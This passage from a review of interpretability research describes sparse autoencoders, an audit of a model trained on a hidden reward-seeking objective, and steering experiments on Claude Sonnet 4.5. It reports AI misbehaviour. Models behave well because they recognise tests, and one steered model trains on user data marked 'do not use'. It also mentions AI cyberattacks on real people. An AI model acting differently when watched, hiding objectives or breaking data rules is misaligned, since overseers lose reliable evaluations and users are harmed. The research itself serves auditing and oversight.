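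Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind. One of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones was for question marks, and they found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before the main test. This presumably helped the linear probe too, so the published comparison understates what the features contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without a sparse autoencoder, by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it rated highest.

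*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists a few earlier successes. In the study that Casper had praised in 2024, Marks and colleagues used features to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Another group found undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. A third used features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, and did better than the baselines when labelled data was scarce. Each study looked at one example in detail, and some compared their results with alternatives more rigorously than others.

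Anthropic published the best-known search for a hidden problem in March 2025. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that score answers during training, would rate highly. The model had read about supposed flaws in these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

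The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model in tricky ways and searched its training data. The exercise therefore shows that features can be part of a successful audit, but not that they are necessary. It also provides little evidence about models whose training data contains no documents describing the problem.

Newer tools have done well at similar tasks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with written text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the vector from the description. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

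The descriptions are easier to read than a list of several hundred features, but a fluent description can be wrong because the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Shone and Dunlap found that ordinary neurons can also help an auditor find behaviours that finetuning has hidden in a model.

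### Examining released models

Anthropic has also used features to examine models shortly before release. The most detailed public example is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's September 2025 report on how it tested the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because a scenario looked like a test, the safety results would be misleading.

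The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model from partway through finetuning and checked that it also worked on other versions. They then compared feature activations in an early version and the final one on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Several of the features whose activation increased the most relate to fakery. One responds to fake or suspicious content, another to fiction and a third to machine-generated text. A feature for AI safety and the online communities that discuss it also became more active.

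Some other changes were more reassuring. A feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters had become less active on these scenarios, as had one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. On a test of flattery, features for factual explanation had become more active, which fits the model's tendency to correct users more often.

To find out whether the sense of being tested affected behaviour, the team steered the model away from ten features connected with fakery, fiction and tests. They also steered it away from four directions, each made by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario".

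| Scenarios | Normally mentions a test | Misbehaves normally | Misbehaves when steered | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 synthetic temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the synthetic temptations, steering with each direction made the model mention tests less often. Steering away from ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on this and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the results. In longer automated conversations, steering away from the feature for fake content had particularly strong effects. In one case, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", acknowledging that this broke the rules.

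Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. The evidence for both claims seems reasonable. Even with the most effective steering, the final version misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4 in synthetic scenarios designed to tempt it. An earlier version was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

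The features were much less useful for predicting what the model would do without steering. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 100 prompts from the earlier version and tried to tell good from bad behaviour using the four features that had stood out in the comparison. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. A monitor based on them would miss a lot of bad behaviour or raise many false alarms.

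It is also unclear how much the dictionary added. Directions found by simple subtraction worked too, and the one for fictional scenarios was among the most effective in the longer conversations. In 2024, directions from one or two examples had mostly failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary's main contribution was to show which concepts had grown stronger during training, without anyone having to name them first. In this case, though, researchers already knew where to look from the model's own remarks about tests.

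Anthropic kept using features after that. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of its methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Some of its features represented strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing, and researchers used attribution to find those that affected the model's actions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

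### The argument over priorities

Google DeepMind's team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after its test of harmful intent. That negative result alone would not have been enough, but there were others, including AxBench on steering and a study on removing dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They suspected the field had invested too much in autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues later cited the growing number of negative results as a reason to check whether autoencoders recover meaningful features at all.

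Smith and colleagues still expected sparse autoencoders to help with puzzling failures, where researchers don't know what they are looking for. Kenny Peng and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that people should use them to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. This fits most of the evidence. Features did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent and worse than prompting in AxBench, and in both cases the researchers knew the concept in advance. Features were more useful for spotting the question marks, the academic formatting and the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

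However, discovery is much harder to test fairly than detection. A linear probe can be scored, but a discovery is usually reported with an account of how someone made it, and rarely has a second team looked for the same thing without a dictionary. When researchers did try other methods on the same data, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, they often found the same flaws.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the whole approach in May 2025. They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to explain one through small parts that a person can follow. They recommended starting from a model's overall behaviour and broad internal patterns, and cited Google DeepMind's decision as a sign that the approach they rejected was failing. The DeepMind result supports them on detecting harmful intent, since a linear probe for it is close to what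 they recommended. But their argument doesn't account for the cases where researchers did learn something from a feature, such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the case for continuing a month earlier. He thought it unacceptable for people not to understand how such powerful systems work, and compared the long-term goal to a brain scan that could reveal lies, flaws or a desire for power. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and cited the exercise with the hidden objective as early practical evidence. His argument is mostly about how valuable such a scan would be, and gives less reason to think that sparse autoencoders in particular will provide it.

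In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress with experiments.

### What Anthropic relies on in late 2026

Anthropic has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

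One reason was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, so people learn less from reading what it writes, and methods that inspect activations become more important. Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved seriously, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems. Lindsey wrote that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

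Sparse autoencoders are still used, but they no longer dominate the work. In June 2026, Anthropic published notes from its Fellows programme that described them as "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Anthropic's October notes covered a different method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at one layer affect later ones and averages these estimates over many tokens. This produces a single linear map for each layer, with no dictionary of features, and the map is used to read out the concepts the model is representing.
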